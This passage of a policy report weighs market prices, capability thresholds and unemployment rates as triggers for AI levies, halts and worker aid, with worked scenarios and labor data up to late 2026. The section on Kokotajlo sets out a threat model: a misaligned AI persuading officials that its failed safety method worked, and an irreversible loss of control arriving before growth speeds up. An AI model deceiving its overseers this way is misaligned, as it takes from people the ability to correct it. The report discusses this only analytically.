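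A trigger set at a one-point rise would therefore have fired for reasons nobody fully understands. In the bond example, a 10 percent chance of transformative AI within 30 years added only about 0.4 points, less than half of this rise. Klein (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Rates*, argues based on the 1990s that current real rates are too low for a lasting productivity boom.

### Prediction markets

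A prediction market avoids some of this ambiguity because its contract is tied to a specific event. A contract might pay $1 if American unemployment exceeds 10 percent before 2029. If it trades at 30 cents, traders think the chance is roughly 30 percent.

The warning can still be short. Björkegren notes that an active market on which week GPT-5 would be released began to move on August 3, 2025, four days before the release. That would be enough time to call a meeting, but not to build safeguards.

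Metaculus offers longer-range forecasts, but it isn't a betting market, so its forecasters don't lose money when they are wrong. Since fall 2023, its forecast for human-level AI before 2040 has stayed above 95 percent, according to Andrews and Farboodi. A forecast that high has little room to rise as a warning of a jump. More specific questions attract fewer people. As of June 4, 2026, more than 1,900 people had taken part in the main question about general AI, but only 144 in one about when world output would first grow by more than 30 percent in a year.

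The wording of a question matters as much as its popularity. The main Metaculus question requires one system to pass a demanding conversation test, do well on tests of knowledge and have general robotic abilities. A model that could automate all of a developer's research but couldn't control a robot wouldn't count. A safety trigger based on that forecast might not activate until robotics improved, even if the model was already building its successor.

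Unemployment is easier to define, because a contract can use the official rate, but it is harder to forecast. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how fast AI will improve. A price of 30 cents might therefore mean that traders are confident about the technology but have little idea how quickly employers will use it.

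Small markets are cheap to manipulate. Suppose a contract on an AI disaster trades at 20 cents, which is the correct price, and a halt begins if it reaches 50. Other traders are offering 10,000 contracts at each price from 21 to 50 cents. Someone who wanted a competitor's work halted could buy them all for $106,500. The contracts would be worth $60,000 on average, so the buyer would lose an average of $46,500 by triggering the halt.

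Other traders would normally correct the price by selling, since they would get 50 cents for a contract worth 20. But they might not bother if the contract runs for many years. For each contract, a seller has to set aside 50 cents, which together with the buyer's 50 cents covers the dollar owed if the disaster happens. The seller gets back 80 cents on average. That is a 60 percent return if the contract ends in a year, but only 4.8 percent a year if it ends in ten. Few people would tie up their money for a decade to earn that, especially if the exchange might not last that long.

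A contract that pays $1 if AI kills everyone should trade near zero whether the risk is 0.1 percent or 50 percent, because nobody could collect. Andrews and Farboodi similarly assume that bonds are worth nothing to investors after human extinction. Contracts on smaller catastrophes could trade above or below the probability traders assign to the event. Traders might pay extra for money that would arrive when they badly needed it, or less if they thought the exchange would collapse too.

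People can bet on human extinction by paying the pessimist first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hadn't ended the world by 2030. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky gains on average if the chance of extinction by then is more than 50 percent. The bet is a loan, which is why Chow and colleagues look for signs of fear of extinction in interest rates.

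### When a price anticipates the policy

Using any of these prices as a trigger is circular, because the price depends on whether traders expect the policy it would trigger.

Suppose a levy would reduce an AI company's value by 20 percent, from 110 to 88, and the government imposes the levy if the company's price exceeds 100. If traders expect no levy, they pay 110, which triggers it. If they expect the levy, they pay 88, which doesn't trigger it. Traders who understand the rule therefore can't settle on any price. The same problem arises for every company worth between 100 and 125 without the levy, because a 20 percent reduction would bring its price down to 100 or less.

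Now suppose the government will harm the company, for example by canceling its contracts, if the price is below 100. The company is again worth 110 if left alone and 88 otherwise. If traders expect the government to leave it alone, they pay 110, and the government leaves it alone. If they expect the government to cancel the contracts, they pay 88, and the government cancels them. Either expectation would prove correct, so a rumor could ruin a sound company. A speculator who sold borrowed shares at 110 and then started the rumor could buy them back at 88.

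A prediction market used for safety would have the same problem as the levy. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 20 percent without a halt and 2 percent with one, and a halt starts when a contract that pays $1 in a disaster trades above 10 cents. If traders expect a halt, they pay 2 cents and no halt occurs, but if they expect no halt, they pay 20 cents and start one.

*Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy* (Bernanke and Woodford, 1997) examines this question for a central bank that sets policy according to private forecasts of inflation, including those implied by asset prices. It finds that strict versions of this policy typically leave no consistent set of expectations. If everyone trusts the bank to correct any rise in inflation, nobody forecasts a rise, and the bank can no longer use the forecasts to decide when to act.

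Using prices as triggers can also discourage the research that makes prices informative. Bond and Goldstein (2009), in *Using Market Prices as a Guide for Government Intervention*, show how this can happen when a government corrects the problems that prices reveal. Suppose a trader discovers that a company's shares, priced at 100, are really worth 80. Betting against them would normally earn 20 a share. If the falling price prompts a rescue that restores their value to 98, the trader earns only 2 a share and may not investigate the next company.

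### Bank bonds with a market trigger

After the 2008 financial crisis, economists proposed bonds that would turn into shares when a bank's share price fell too low, so that the bank would owe less when it was in trouble. In *On the Design of Contingent Capital with Market Trigger* (2010), Sundaresan and Wang found that such bonds can have the same problems as the levy and the canceled contracts.

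For example, suppose a bank has 10 shares and owes $50 on these bonds, which convert if the share price is $8 or less. The total in this table is the combined value of the shares and bonds.

| New shares for bondholders | Total value | Share price without conversion | Share price with conversion | Consistent prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $140 | $9.00 | $7.00 | Both |
| 5 | $125 | $7.50 | $8.33 | Neither |
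| 6.25 | $140 | $9.00 | $8.62 | $9.00 only |
| 6.25 | $120 | $7.00 | $7.38 | $7.38 only |

With 10 new shares, conversion takes money from the old shareholders, so fear of conversion can cause it. With 5, conversion benefits them, so the price recovers above $8 as soon as traders expect conversion. With 6.25, the new shares are worth exactly $50 at the trigger price, and nobody gains or loses from conversion at that price.

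Sundaresan and Wang found that the bonds reliably have a single consistent price only if traders expect conversion to transfer no value. But a bank's managers then face no penalty for taking too much risk, which removes one reason for having the bonds, so Sundaresan and Wang saw a need to explore other designs. The condition may also be stricter than necessary. In *On Equilibrium When Contingent Capital Has a Market Trigger*, Pennacchi and Tchistyi (2019) found an error that invalidated a theorem in the 2015 version of Sundaresan and Wang's paper.

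McDonald (2011), in *Contingent Capital with a Dual Price Trigger*, adds a second condition, that an index of financial institutions must also be low. A speculator who wanted to force one bank's bonds to convert in good times would then have to push down the index too. The condition gives much less protection in a general crash, when the index is already low.

### Making a price trigger workable

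For a levy on AI companies, the simplest repair is a sliding rate. Suppose the levy rises steadily from zero at a price of 90 to 20 percent at a price of 110. The company worth 110 without a levy then has one consistent price, about 99.5, at which the levy is about 9.5 percent:

110 × (1 − 0.095) ≈ 99.5

A small change in the price now causes only a small change in the levy. A halt is harder to adjust this way, although a government could slow a project or limit its computing power before stopping it.

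The government can also combine the price with its own information. Bond, Goldstein and Prescott (2010), in *Market-Based Corrective Actions*, study regulators who learn from prices that already reflect what the regulators are expected to do. In the levy example, a price of 88 could mean that the company is worth 110 and is expected to pay, or that it is worth 88 and isn't. If the company's accounts show that it is worth at least 100 before any levy, officials can tell that it is worth 110 and impose the levy, as traders expected. Bond, Goldstein and Prescott conclude that this works only if the regulator's information isn't too much worse than the traders'. Bernanke and Woodford similarly conclude that a central bank needs its own model of the economy.

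For AI, the officials' own information would include test results and records of internal use. A government without access to this information would be tempted to rely on prices instead, but it would also have trouble interpreting those prices.

Bond, Goldstein and Prescott add that the type of security matters. A contract on a company's profits before the levy, for example, would avoid most of the problem because the levy wouldn't reduce what the contract paid. For AI safety, a market could take bets on whether a disaster will happen without a halt, and refund them all if a halt occurs. The price then wouldn't fall just because traders expected a halt. It could still be misleading, because the government would be most likely to let work continue when it had private evidence that the danger was low, and traders would take that into account.

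Secrecy might also help, since Bond and Goldstein find in *Government Intervention and Information Aggregation by Prices* that a government that learns from prices should limit its transparency in some respects. That would be a problem for a policy trigger, because its main attraction is that everyone knows the rule in advance.

The circular problem is smallest when the response hardly affects what traders are betting on. The 20 percent levy leaves no consistent price for companies worth between 100 and 125. If a price above 100 triggered only an inspection costing 0.1 percent of a company's value, that range would shrink to between 100 and about 100.1. Likewise, a market on unemployment could trigger longer benefits with little circularity if, as the better evidence suggests, longer benefits barely raise unemployment.

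## Which triggers fire first if capability jumps ahead of the economy

A government choosing between a market price, a test result and the unemployment rate as a trigger would want to know how far apart they would fire. The gap depends on how long the developer keeps a new model in-house and how long employers then take to replace people with it. Three hypothetical scenarios cover much of the range. In each, a developer finishes a model in January 2027 that crosses one of the developer's own capability thresholds, such as the one for help with biological weapons.

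- Gradual diffusion: the model is only slightly better than the last one. The developer releases it in February 2027. Employers adopt it slowly, and from February 2028 unemployment rises by 0.1 percentage points every three months.
- Quick release: the model is far better than the last one and can do much of an office worker's job. The developer releases it in February 2027. A year later, unemployment starts rising by 0.3 points a month, about the pace of the Great Recession.
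- Internal use first: the model is the same as in the quick release, but only the developer's staff can use it until November 2027. Unemployment starts rising by 0.3 points a month in November 2028.

The dates also depend on these assumptions:

- Every rule is already in force and acts automatically once the figures come out.
- The developer tests the model in January 2027, before its staff start using it.
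- Unemployment starts at 4.0 percent, the November 2026 rate in Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), and U-4 stays 0.2 points higher. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes each month's figures early in the next month. Its 2027 calendar puts every release between the 2nd and the 8th.
- The developer is worth $1.5 trillion at the start, as Anthropic was when it listed its shares. Its value doubles in the month of release if the model is a jump, and otherwise grows by 20 percent a year. The valuation trigger requires a monthly average above $3 trillion.
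- US growth passes 4 percent, and the developer's profits pass 0.1 percent of gross world product, in 2029 after a quick release and in 2030 after a period of internal use. With gradual diffusion, neither happens, because rivals keep up and the gains are spread thinly.
- A year's growth figure comes out the following January, and the figure for world output the following June.

| Trigger | Gradual diffusion | Quick release | Internal use first |
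|---|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | January 2027 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Rule that applies on release | February 2027 | February 2027 | November 2027 |
| Developer worth over $3 trillion | November 2030 | March 2027 | December 2027 |
| House tax on AI companies begins to rise | March 2030 | May 2028 | February 2029 |
| Senate's 0.5-point rule | Never | May 2028 | February 2029 |
| Schatz's rule | May 2032 | January 2029 | October 2029 |
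| Anthropic's 10 percent tier | December 2042 | October 2029 | July 2030 |
| US growth above 4 percent | Never | January 2030 | January 2031 |
| Developer's profits above 0.1 percent of world output | Never | June 2030 | June 2031 |

After a quick release, the capability threshold fires 16 months before any unemployment rule. If staff use the model first, the gap is 25 months. Most of it is the wait for job losses to begin. For the Senate's 0.5-point rule after a quick release, the detection delay is:

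13 months for the effect to appear + 1 month to measure it + 2 months for the average to climb + 0 months to act = 16 months

Schatz's rule takes 24 months, because unemployment must pass 5.5 percent and then stay above that level for six months. The profit trigger takes about three and a half years: two years before the large profits begin, one year to earn them, and six months to get the figure for world output.

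After a quick release, the date the Senate rule fires depends more on when job losses start than on how fast they grow. If unemployment rose by a full percentage point per month, the rule would fire in April 2028 instead of May. If job losses began three months after release, it would fire in August 2027, still seven months after the threshold. Shortening internal use to six months would bring the first unemployment trigger forward to November 2028, and extending it to twelve would push it back to May 2029.

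With gradual diffusion, the House tax starts to rise eight months before the valuation trigger fires, so price-based triggers don't always fire first. The Senate's 0.5-point rule misses the slow rise, but the same bill's flat 5.5 percent trigger would fire in November 2031.

January 2027 is the least certain date in the table. If the developer tests its models only before release, and staff use the model for nine months first, the threshold would fire in about October 2027 instead. If the tests miss the ability, the threshold wouldn't fire at all. The valuation dates are also optimistic, since share prices haven't moved consistently around past releases.

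### Kokotajlo's argument against output as a measure

A delay of 16 or 25 months is harmless unless something irreversible happens in the meantime. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) that the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, could come well before any visible disaster. It could come, for example, when a company finishes training a model that it wrongly believes is safe.

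Advances in AI would cause both faster growth and a point of no return, but perhaps through different abilities and after different delays. Kokotajlo sees no reason to expect them at the same time, so growth could speed up years before or after the point of no return.

Kokotajlo gives several reasons why AI might affect political power before it speeds up economic growth. To speed up the whole economy, AI has to be cheaper than the people it replaces, and companies have to design products, build factories and compete with established firms. Gaining political power might take only one very capable system. Kokotajlo imagines an AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. No employer would use it to replace a clerk, but running it all year would cost about $88 million, which a government or a large company could easily afford.

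If the method used to make the AI safe had failed, the AI might only need to help persuade officials that the method had worked and that the critics were paranoid, without having to seize anything. Rival powers might also keep their best systems to themselves, so that the technology advanced without much effect on trade.

Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonization. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and people elsewhere could do little to reverse this. World growth didn't pick up much until around 1850. The example shows that power can shift long before world output accelerates, but world output is about the slowest economic indicator available. Shipments of silver from the Americas would have revealed the change much earlier. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on the analogy, and he accepts that the market value of leading AI projects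 would be a significantly better measure than world output.

One objection is that AI can be useful in far more ways than it can be catastrophic, so some economic acceleration should come first. Kokotajlo replies that faster growth might require automating perhaps 30 percent of what people do, and that by then AI could plausibly do enough to cause at least one point of no return. The 30 percent is a guess. The reply is about growth in the whole economy, so it doesn't rule out earlier signs of acceleration in a few industries.

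He claims only that the point of no return has a good chance of coming before growth accelerates, not that it probably will. Even if that chance were one in four, a government that waited for faster growth before acting on safety would be taking an enormous risk to avoid some needless safeguards.

### Narayanan and Kapoor on diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments have more time to act. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they describe a long chain of causes between an advance in AI and its effects on society. They write that benefits and risks arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed". Governments can therefore act at many points along the chain and need to worry less about how quickly AI capabilities improve.

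*AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, divides AI's path into the economy into four steps: methods, products, early adoption and adaptation. Companies can speed up the first two, but the last depends on things like laws, training and how organizations divide up work. Air traffic control, for example, still uses mid-20th-century technology even though the drawbacks are obvious.

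Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish deployment from diffusion. A company can offer a new ability to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but they may not use it. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1 percent of users used one on a given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11 percent in 2023 to 12 percent in 2024.

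They treat crossing a capability threshold as necessary but not always sufficient for large effects, and they plan to turn their project for testing AI agents into an early warning system. They would presumably object to a rule that assumed large effects would follow soon after a model crossed a threshold.

### Testing the two arguments

Kokotajlo is right that output responds late. Anthropic and OpenAI together have about $107 billion in yearly revenue. If that doubled in a year, and every added dollar counted as new American output, it would add less than 0.4 points to growth in a $30 trillion economy. One of the fastest expansions in business history would therefore not set off a 4 percent growth trigger.

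He is also right that dangerous abilities can arrive before growth does. OpenAI's Astra turned unknown software flaws into working attacks in a year when the IMF expected the world economy to grow by an unremarkable 3.1 percent. But his argument also requires that a dangerous ability lead to an irreversible loss of control, and there isn't enough evidence to tell whether it would. OpenAI delayed Astra and strengthened its safeguards, the kind of correction that would be impossible after a point of no return.

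Narayanan and Kapoor's argument works well for jobs, because employers have to reorganize their work before AI can replace many people, but less well for harms that need only one user. Someone who wants to attack a hospital's computers doesn't have to wait for others to adopt the same model.

The argument is weaker still for internal use. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face had no customers. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably answer that using a model inside the company is a form of deployment. But then deployment can begin on the day the model is finished, and their argument no longer gives a reason to expect the extra time.

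Physical obstacles are a good reason to expect a delay between a model gaining a dangerous ability and that ability causing harm. In a laboratory trial with 153 novices, AI help made no significant difference to completing the core tasks, so a model that passes a virology test may still be some way from enabling an attack. But this delay could be much shorter than the one between ability and economic growth.

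The disagreement also depends on whether AI can speed up its own development. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement and that external obstacles would limit its effects anyway, though they admit in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if it arrives. Their claim that it was nowhere close looks weaker since METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and tentatively attributed most of the speedup to AI.

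### The record up to December 2026

Anthropic first treated a model as reaching its biological threshold in May 2025, when American unemployment was about 4.2 percent. Since then, OpenAI has judged Astra to be Critical in cybersecurity, and unemployment has fallen to 4.0 percent as of November 2026.

Hiring is weaker than that rate suggests. According to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026), employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when economists had expected them to add 90,000. The Labor Department also lowered its combined figures for September and October by 78,000 jobs, mostly by revising September's gain from 60,000 to 3,000. A trigger based on monthly job growth would need a rule for cases where a later revision reverses the result.

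Unemployment has stayed low partly because few new people are looking for work. In Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), the economist Dean Baker says job growth averaged 47,000 a month over three months, which most estimates suggest is enough to hold unemployment steady when net immigration is near zero. Weak demand for workers can therefore persist without setting off an unemployment trigger.

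Participation matters as well. In November, 61.8 percent of adults were in the labor force and 59.3 percent had jobs. If one more adult in every hundred had been looking for work and failing to find it, unemployment would have been:

(62.8 − 59.3) / 62.8 = 5.6 percent

That is above Schatz's level, with the same number of jobs. AI didn't necessarily push those people out. Many adults outside the labor force have retired, and CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the hiring slowdown to high interest rates and inflation.

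None of the unemployment rules would have fired on the November figures. The rates in the House tax would be at their lowest. Schatz's rule would fire only if unemployment rose by more than 1.5 points and stayed there, and Anthropic's middle tier only if it rose by about six points.

Some other economic triggers would have fired, or nearly so:

| Trigger | Latest figure | Would it have fired? |
|---|---|---|
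| An AI developer worth over $1 trillion | Anthropic listed at about $1.5 trillion | Yes |
| A company's profits above 0.1 percent of world output | Nvidia at about 0.22 percent | Yes, for a chip supplier |
| Falling labor force participation | 61.8 percent, down 0.1 points in a month | Yes, if one month is enough |
| A fall in average hourly pay | Up 3.0 percent in a year | No |
| Productivity growth above 3 percent | 3.6 percent for the quarter at an annual rate, 2.1 percent over the year | Depends on the period |
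| Workers' share of income below half | 49.6 percent or 52.8 percent | Depends on the measure |

Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives the change from the previous quarter as if it had continued for a year, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* compares the same quarter with the third quarter of 2025. The year-over-year figure is less erratic, so it would be the better choice for a trigger, but it would respond more slowly to a real acceleration.

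The two income shares differ because they measure different things. Pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that this puts 2026 on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. The 52.8 percent figure is a separate official measure for the second quarter and is also a record low.

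The labor share began to fall long before AI, though a payment that started at either record low would look like a response to it. In EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), the Federal Reserve's Michael Barr says that the decline began in 2001. The economist Gregory Daco told Roytburg (2026), in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, that the productivity gains so far also predate AI. The payment would therefore be a false alarm if the policy is meant to detect AI, but not if it is meant to share income when workers receive less of it.

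Bores's AI Dividend might have started paying, depending on how Congress wrote it. Participation has fallen and productivity has grown much faster than employment, but the economy has still added an average of 71,000 jobs a month this year. The national pay figures don't show whether wages have fallen in the sectors that AI affects most. If the law required all three of his indicators, a dispute over which sectors count would probably be delaying payments.

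### Studies of exposed workers

National figures could hide job losses among the people AI affects first. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford, looked for such losses in payroll records. Its first version, from August 2025, found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to other workers.

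A loss that size would barely raise the national unemployment rate. Suppose three million people that age work in those occupations. If 13 percent of them lost their jobs and all kept looking for work, the rate would rise by about 0.2 percentage points, less than half the increase the Senate's rule requires.

It isn't clear that AI is responsible. The economist Liya Palagashvili reviewed the evidence for a Senate subcommittee in July in *AI and the American Workforce* (2026). A later study by Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory at Anthropic found tentative signs that fewer people aged 22 to 25 were getting jobs in occupations exposed to AI, but no systematic rise in unemployment among exposed workers. Job postings in the most exposed occupations peaked in spring 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and young people in occupations with little exposure have also done worse.

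Payroll records also leave out people who work for themselves. Palagashvili found that from 2022–23 to 2025, the number of self-employed people without employees rose by 20 percent in the ten most exposed occupations and hardly changed in the ten least exposed. Some young people missing from the payroll data may be among them, perhaps because AI has made it easier to start a business or because they couldn't find a job.

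In a national survey that Palagashvili cites, more than 95 percent of companies that use AI said it hadn't changed their total employment. AI assisted workers at 44 percent of the firms, replaced tasks at 10 percent and created new ones at 11 percent. Federal Reserve staff likewise concluded in July that the economy was still in a phase of building AI rather than one of broad job losses.

The record so far looks more like gradual diffusion than a jump, but the latest unemployment figures can't show whether a jump has already happened. In the quick-release scenario, the first unemployment trigger fires 16 months after the threshold. Counting from May 2025, it would have fired in September 2026, but no trigger did. The models of May 2025 could help with office work without doing most of it, though, so that date may be the wrong starting point. Counting from Astra's release in September 2026,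 the trigger would fire in January 2028.

### Economic harm with no threshold crossed

The economic harm could also come first. Suppose a cheap model can answer customers' emails and process invoices but fails every test of dangerous ability. Over three years, employers use it to replace two million people, who then can't find other work. Unemployment rises by about 1.2 percentage points, but no developer has crossed a threshold, because none in the companies' safety frameworks measures the loss of ordinary jobs.

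Such a model might not be new. Employers often adopt a technology years after it becomes available, when it is cheaper and other software works with it. If a model crossed a threshold in 2025, that threshold can't provide a new warning when a hotel chain starts using a later version of the model in 2029. If diffusion is gradual, payments tied to the capability threshold would begin in January 2027, more than a year before unemployment starts to rise and more than five years before Schatz's rule fires.

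Unemployment rules would catch the two million, but they could miss workers who move into self-employment. Palagashvili suggests an early sign of AI's effects might be an application for a business tax number rather than a layoff notice. Among management analysts, the share working alone rose from 5.6 to 7.0 percent while total employment kept growing.

Some of those analysts may earn more than before. Others may have lost health insurance and a steady salary without ever being unemployed, and ordinary unemployment insurance generally doesn't cover the self-employed when their clients leave. Neither a capability threshold nor an unemployment rate would detect their loss. Individual tax records could, but usually not until the following year.

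### When the response isn't ready

A trigger that fires on time does no good if the government can't deliver the promised aid. After a quick release, the Senate's rule fires in May 2028. Someone laid off at the start of February in a state that pays 26 weeks of benefits would exhaust them at the beginning of August, so the state would have about three months to set up the extra payments.

Many states needed longer than that to add the pandemic's emergency extensions. Anthropic notes that the states' old computer systems were also overwhelmed by the number of claims and paid out billions of dollars improperly. If a state took five months, the worker laid off in February would get the first extra payment in October, two months after the regular benefits ended. Halving the setup time would help more than moving the trigger a month earlier.

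Speed and accuracy can conflict because a state that pays before checking identities will pay more fraudulent claims. Better systems reduce the conflict. Anthropic says they could check identities and compare claims between states in real time. It also proposes a small government unit to track AI's spread by sector and stress-test the institutions that have to respond. A useful test would be to give a state 100,000 invented claims and a rule change, then measure how long it takes to pay them correctly.

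Many countries have much less to build on. Anthropic cites an estimate that only 52 percent of the world's population has any form of social protection. If a country has no record of who its informal workers are or how to pay them, even a perfectly timed trigger would start a program that couldn't reach them.

Slow public institutions complicate Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that the gradual diffusion of AI gives governments time. The obstacles that keep a business from adopting AI quickly also keep a state agency from replacing its software. The time helps only if governments use it, and public agencies are often slower than the employers they need to keep up with.

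Safeguards have the same problem. If strong protection for a model's weights takes a year to build, and the developer starts when the trigger fires in January 2027, the protection won't be ready until January 2028. A developer that keeps its promise could delay the release until then. But if staff were already using the model, thieves would have had that year to steal it.

The same delay affects a rule that requires outside review before internal use. If the reviewers need six weeks to hire people with the right security clearance, or the company needs six weeks to give them access, either the model goes unused during that time or someone grants an exception. OpenAI worked out Astra's missing safeguards in about a month, but it had only one model in one area to deal with, and it could decide for itself what was enough.

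## Combining triggers, and policies that need none

A government can prepare to make payments before the trigger for them is met. Under a two-stage rule, a capability threshold would start the preparations, such as reserving funds, updating payment systems and passing the necessary laws. An economic trigger would release the money once people had lost income.

### A two-stage rule

Nobody seems to have proposed a rule that joins the two triggers this way, so the worked example below was constructed for this report. Some proposals come close. Anthropic wants governments to improve their data and payment systems now and expand support as unemployment rises, but its plan includes no test of what AI can do. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (2026) also treats better benefit and payment systems as the base for larger programs later. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence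 Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a congressional discussion draft, includes both safety rules and worker assistance, with the latter including a study of a rapid adjustment program for people affected by AI.

*An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* (2025) links AI capability to payments more directly, but it calculates what a society could afford and doesn't propose a trigger. It estimates that AI would have to reach five to seven times the productivity of existing automation before its profits could fund a basic income worth 11 percent of GDP. If the public's share of AI profits rose from 15 to about 33 percent, three times the productivity would be enough. Strong competition raises the requirement because it shrinks the profits. Reaching a capability threshold therefore doesn't guarantee that a government will have the money for the payments.

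In the earlier quick-release scenario, a developer finishes a model in January 2027 that can do much of an office worker's job. Suppose a test of ordinary office work detects this at once and starts the first stage. The Senate's 0.5-point unemployment rule then fires in May 2028 and releases the money.

| Time needed to set up payments | Earliest payment if setup starts in May 2028 | Earliest payment if setup starts in January 2027 | Time saved |
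|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | October 2028 | May 2028 | 5 months |
| 18 months | November 2029 | July 2028 | 16 months |
| 30 months | November 2030 | July 2029 | 16 months |

The saving follows a simple rule:

time saved = the shorter of the setup time and the gap between the two triggers

A state that only has to add weeks to existing benefits might need five months. Someone laid off there at the start of February 2028 would move straight from regular benefits to the extra weeks in August, instead of waiting until October. A program for people outside the system, such as freelancers and graduates who have never had a job, gains the most from an early start because it might need 18 months, since nobody has a list of those people.

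The two-stage rule doesn't shorten the detection delay. In a state that pays only 12 weeks of benefits, the same worker's benefits would run out in late April, a week or two before the trigger fired, however well the state had prepared.

Preparing early may also leave the system unused for years. With gradual diffusion, the Senate bill's flat 5.5 percent trigger fires in November 2031, more than four years after a five-month setup would have finished. Suppose upkeep costs $200 million a year. In the earlier loss model, paying a million households one month late did $200 million of harm that back pay couldn't repair. Upkeep would therefore be fairly cheap insurance, since a year of it would cost about as much as the harm from a one-month delay.

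Drafters would have to decide whether payments need both triggers. If each trigger catches 80 percent of real emergencies and gives a false alarm in 10 percent of ordinary years, and their errors are independent, requiring both would cut false alarms to 1 percent of ordinary years but catch only 64 percent of emergencies. Requiring only one would catch 96 percent of emergencies but give false alarms in 19 percent of ordinary years. The better design lets the economic trigger release payments even if no model crossed the capability threshold. Otherwise, workers replaced by a cheap model below the threshold would get nothing.

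The best objection to a two-stage rule is that governments shouldn't wait for the first stage. Developers have been crossing thresholds since 2025, and better payment systems would be useful in any recession. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argues more generally that uncertainty about AI is no excuse for failing to help workers now. A capability threshold makes more sense for preparations that are expensive or controversial, such as authority to borrow several hundred billion dollars. Legislators who wouldn't grant that authority today might do so if a test showed that AI could do most office work.

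### Revenue and research spending in safety law

Safety laws already mix the two kinds of indicator. California's heaviest duties apply to a developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. Obernolte and Trahan's draft would use the same two figures to define a "large frontier developer", and would exclude any company with revenue of $50 million or less from the definition of a frontier developer.

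Revenue tests protect small companies from paperwork, but they take effect late. Suppose a company trains a very capable model in 2026 and starts selling it in January 2027, earning $100 million a month. Its revenue passes $500 million in June, but it doesn't become a large developer until January 2028. Under the federal draft, it wouldn't even count as a frontier developer during 2027, because it had no revenue the year before. A company that used its model only for its own research could stay outside the definition for years. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling anything.

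A trigger based on research spending would cover such a company much sooner. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that the law should cover large AI developers rather than particular models or uses, and proposes spending on AI research and development as a way to identify them. A developer has to spend this money before it has a model, let alone revenue or profits. At the rate OpenAI spent on research in the first quarter of 2026, it would have passed a threshold of $1 billion a year in about 11 days, years before it expects to break even.

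Regulating the company also avoids some of the disputes described earlier. A spending test would cover Anthropic, for example, even though most of its 2026 models may fall below California's computing limit. The law could also require the company to manage the risks of all its research, without establishing when staff began to "use" a model.

Companies could try to avoid a spending test by relabeling research as something else, though in the United States a federal tax credit for research spending gives them a reason not to. The test may wrongly include companies more often than it misses them. A carmaker that spends $1 billion on self-driving software would meet a test based only on spending even if it never built a general-purpose model, so the law would need to say which kinds of AI count.

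Size thresholds would miss a developer that builds a capable model on a small budget. Suppose a company downloads an open-weight model, spends $40 million on reinforcement learning, and produces a model that can plan cyberattacks as well as the leading ones. The company would be far below the spending threshold and probably below the revenue and computing thresholds too, so it wouldn't have to publish a safety framework or meet the other duties that apply to large developers. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains why this was less of a worry when better models mainly required larger training runs, which regulators can track. As it becomes easier to improve models in other ways, regulators can infer less about a model's capabilities from its developer's size.

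A law could cover any company that crosses either a spending threshold or a capability threshold. The spending threshold would cover large developers before they finished a model, and the capability threshold would cover small ones afterward, provided someone tested their models. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have a federal center develop a definition that is based on abilities relevant to the risks and changes with the technology. It notes that the European Commission can already amend the EU's thresholds, while California's law requires only an annual reassessment.

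### Insurance that pays each worker

Unemployment insurance also has a trigger, but it applies to one person at a time. A worker who loses a job can claim benefits even if national unemployment is 4 percent, so the government doesn't have to detect a trend first. That speed matters to people with few savings. Equitable Growth cites a 2025 Federal Reserve survey in which 37 percent of respondents said they couldn't cover a $400 purchase with cash or its equivalent.

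The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* argues for repairing this system instead of inventing new ones. Nobody knows which workers AI will displace. About a decade ago, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton suggested that people should stop training as radiologists, yet radiology jobs are now more popular than ever. Special subsidies for radiologists would have gone to people who didn't need them. Unemployment insurance avoids this mistake because it pays whoever loses a job, and it already exists in every state. The essay concedes that the system needs modernizing and that many people don't qualify for benefits or can't easily get them.

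Ordinary benefits don't make up for a lower wage in the next job. Wage insurance does, by paying part of the difference for a limited time. The economist Robert Litan has worked on this problem since long before the AI boom. Litan, in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (2026), sets out a plan for workers whom AI disrupts. An older plan that Litan wrote with Lael Brainard and Nicholas Warren in 2005, Brookings' *Insuring America’s Workers in a New Era of Offshoring*, illustrates how the terms and costs of such insurance fit together:

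| Term | In the 2005 plan |
|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Permanently displaced full-time workers who find a new job at lower pay |
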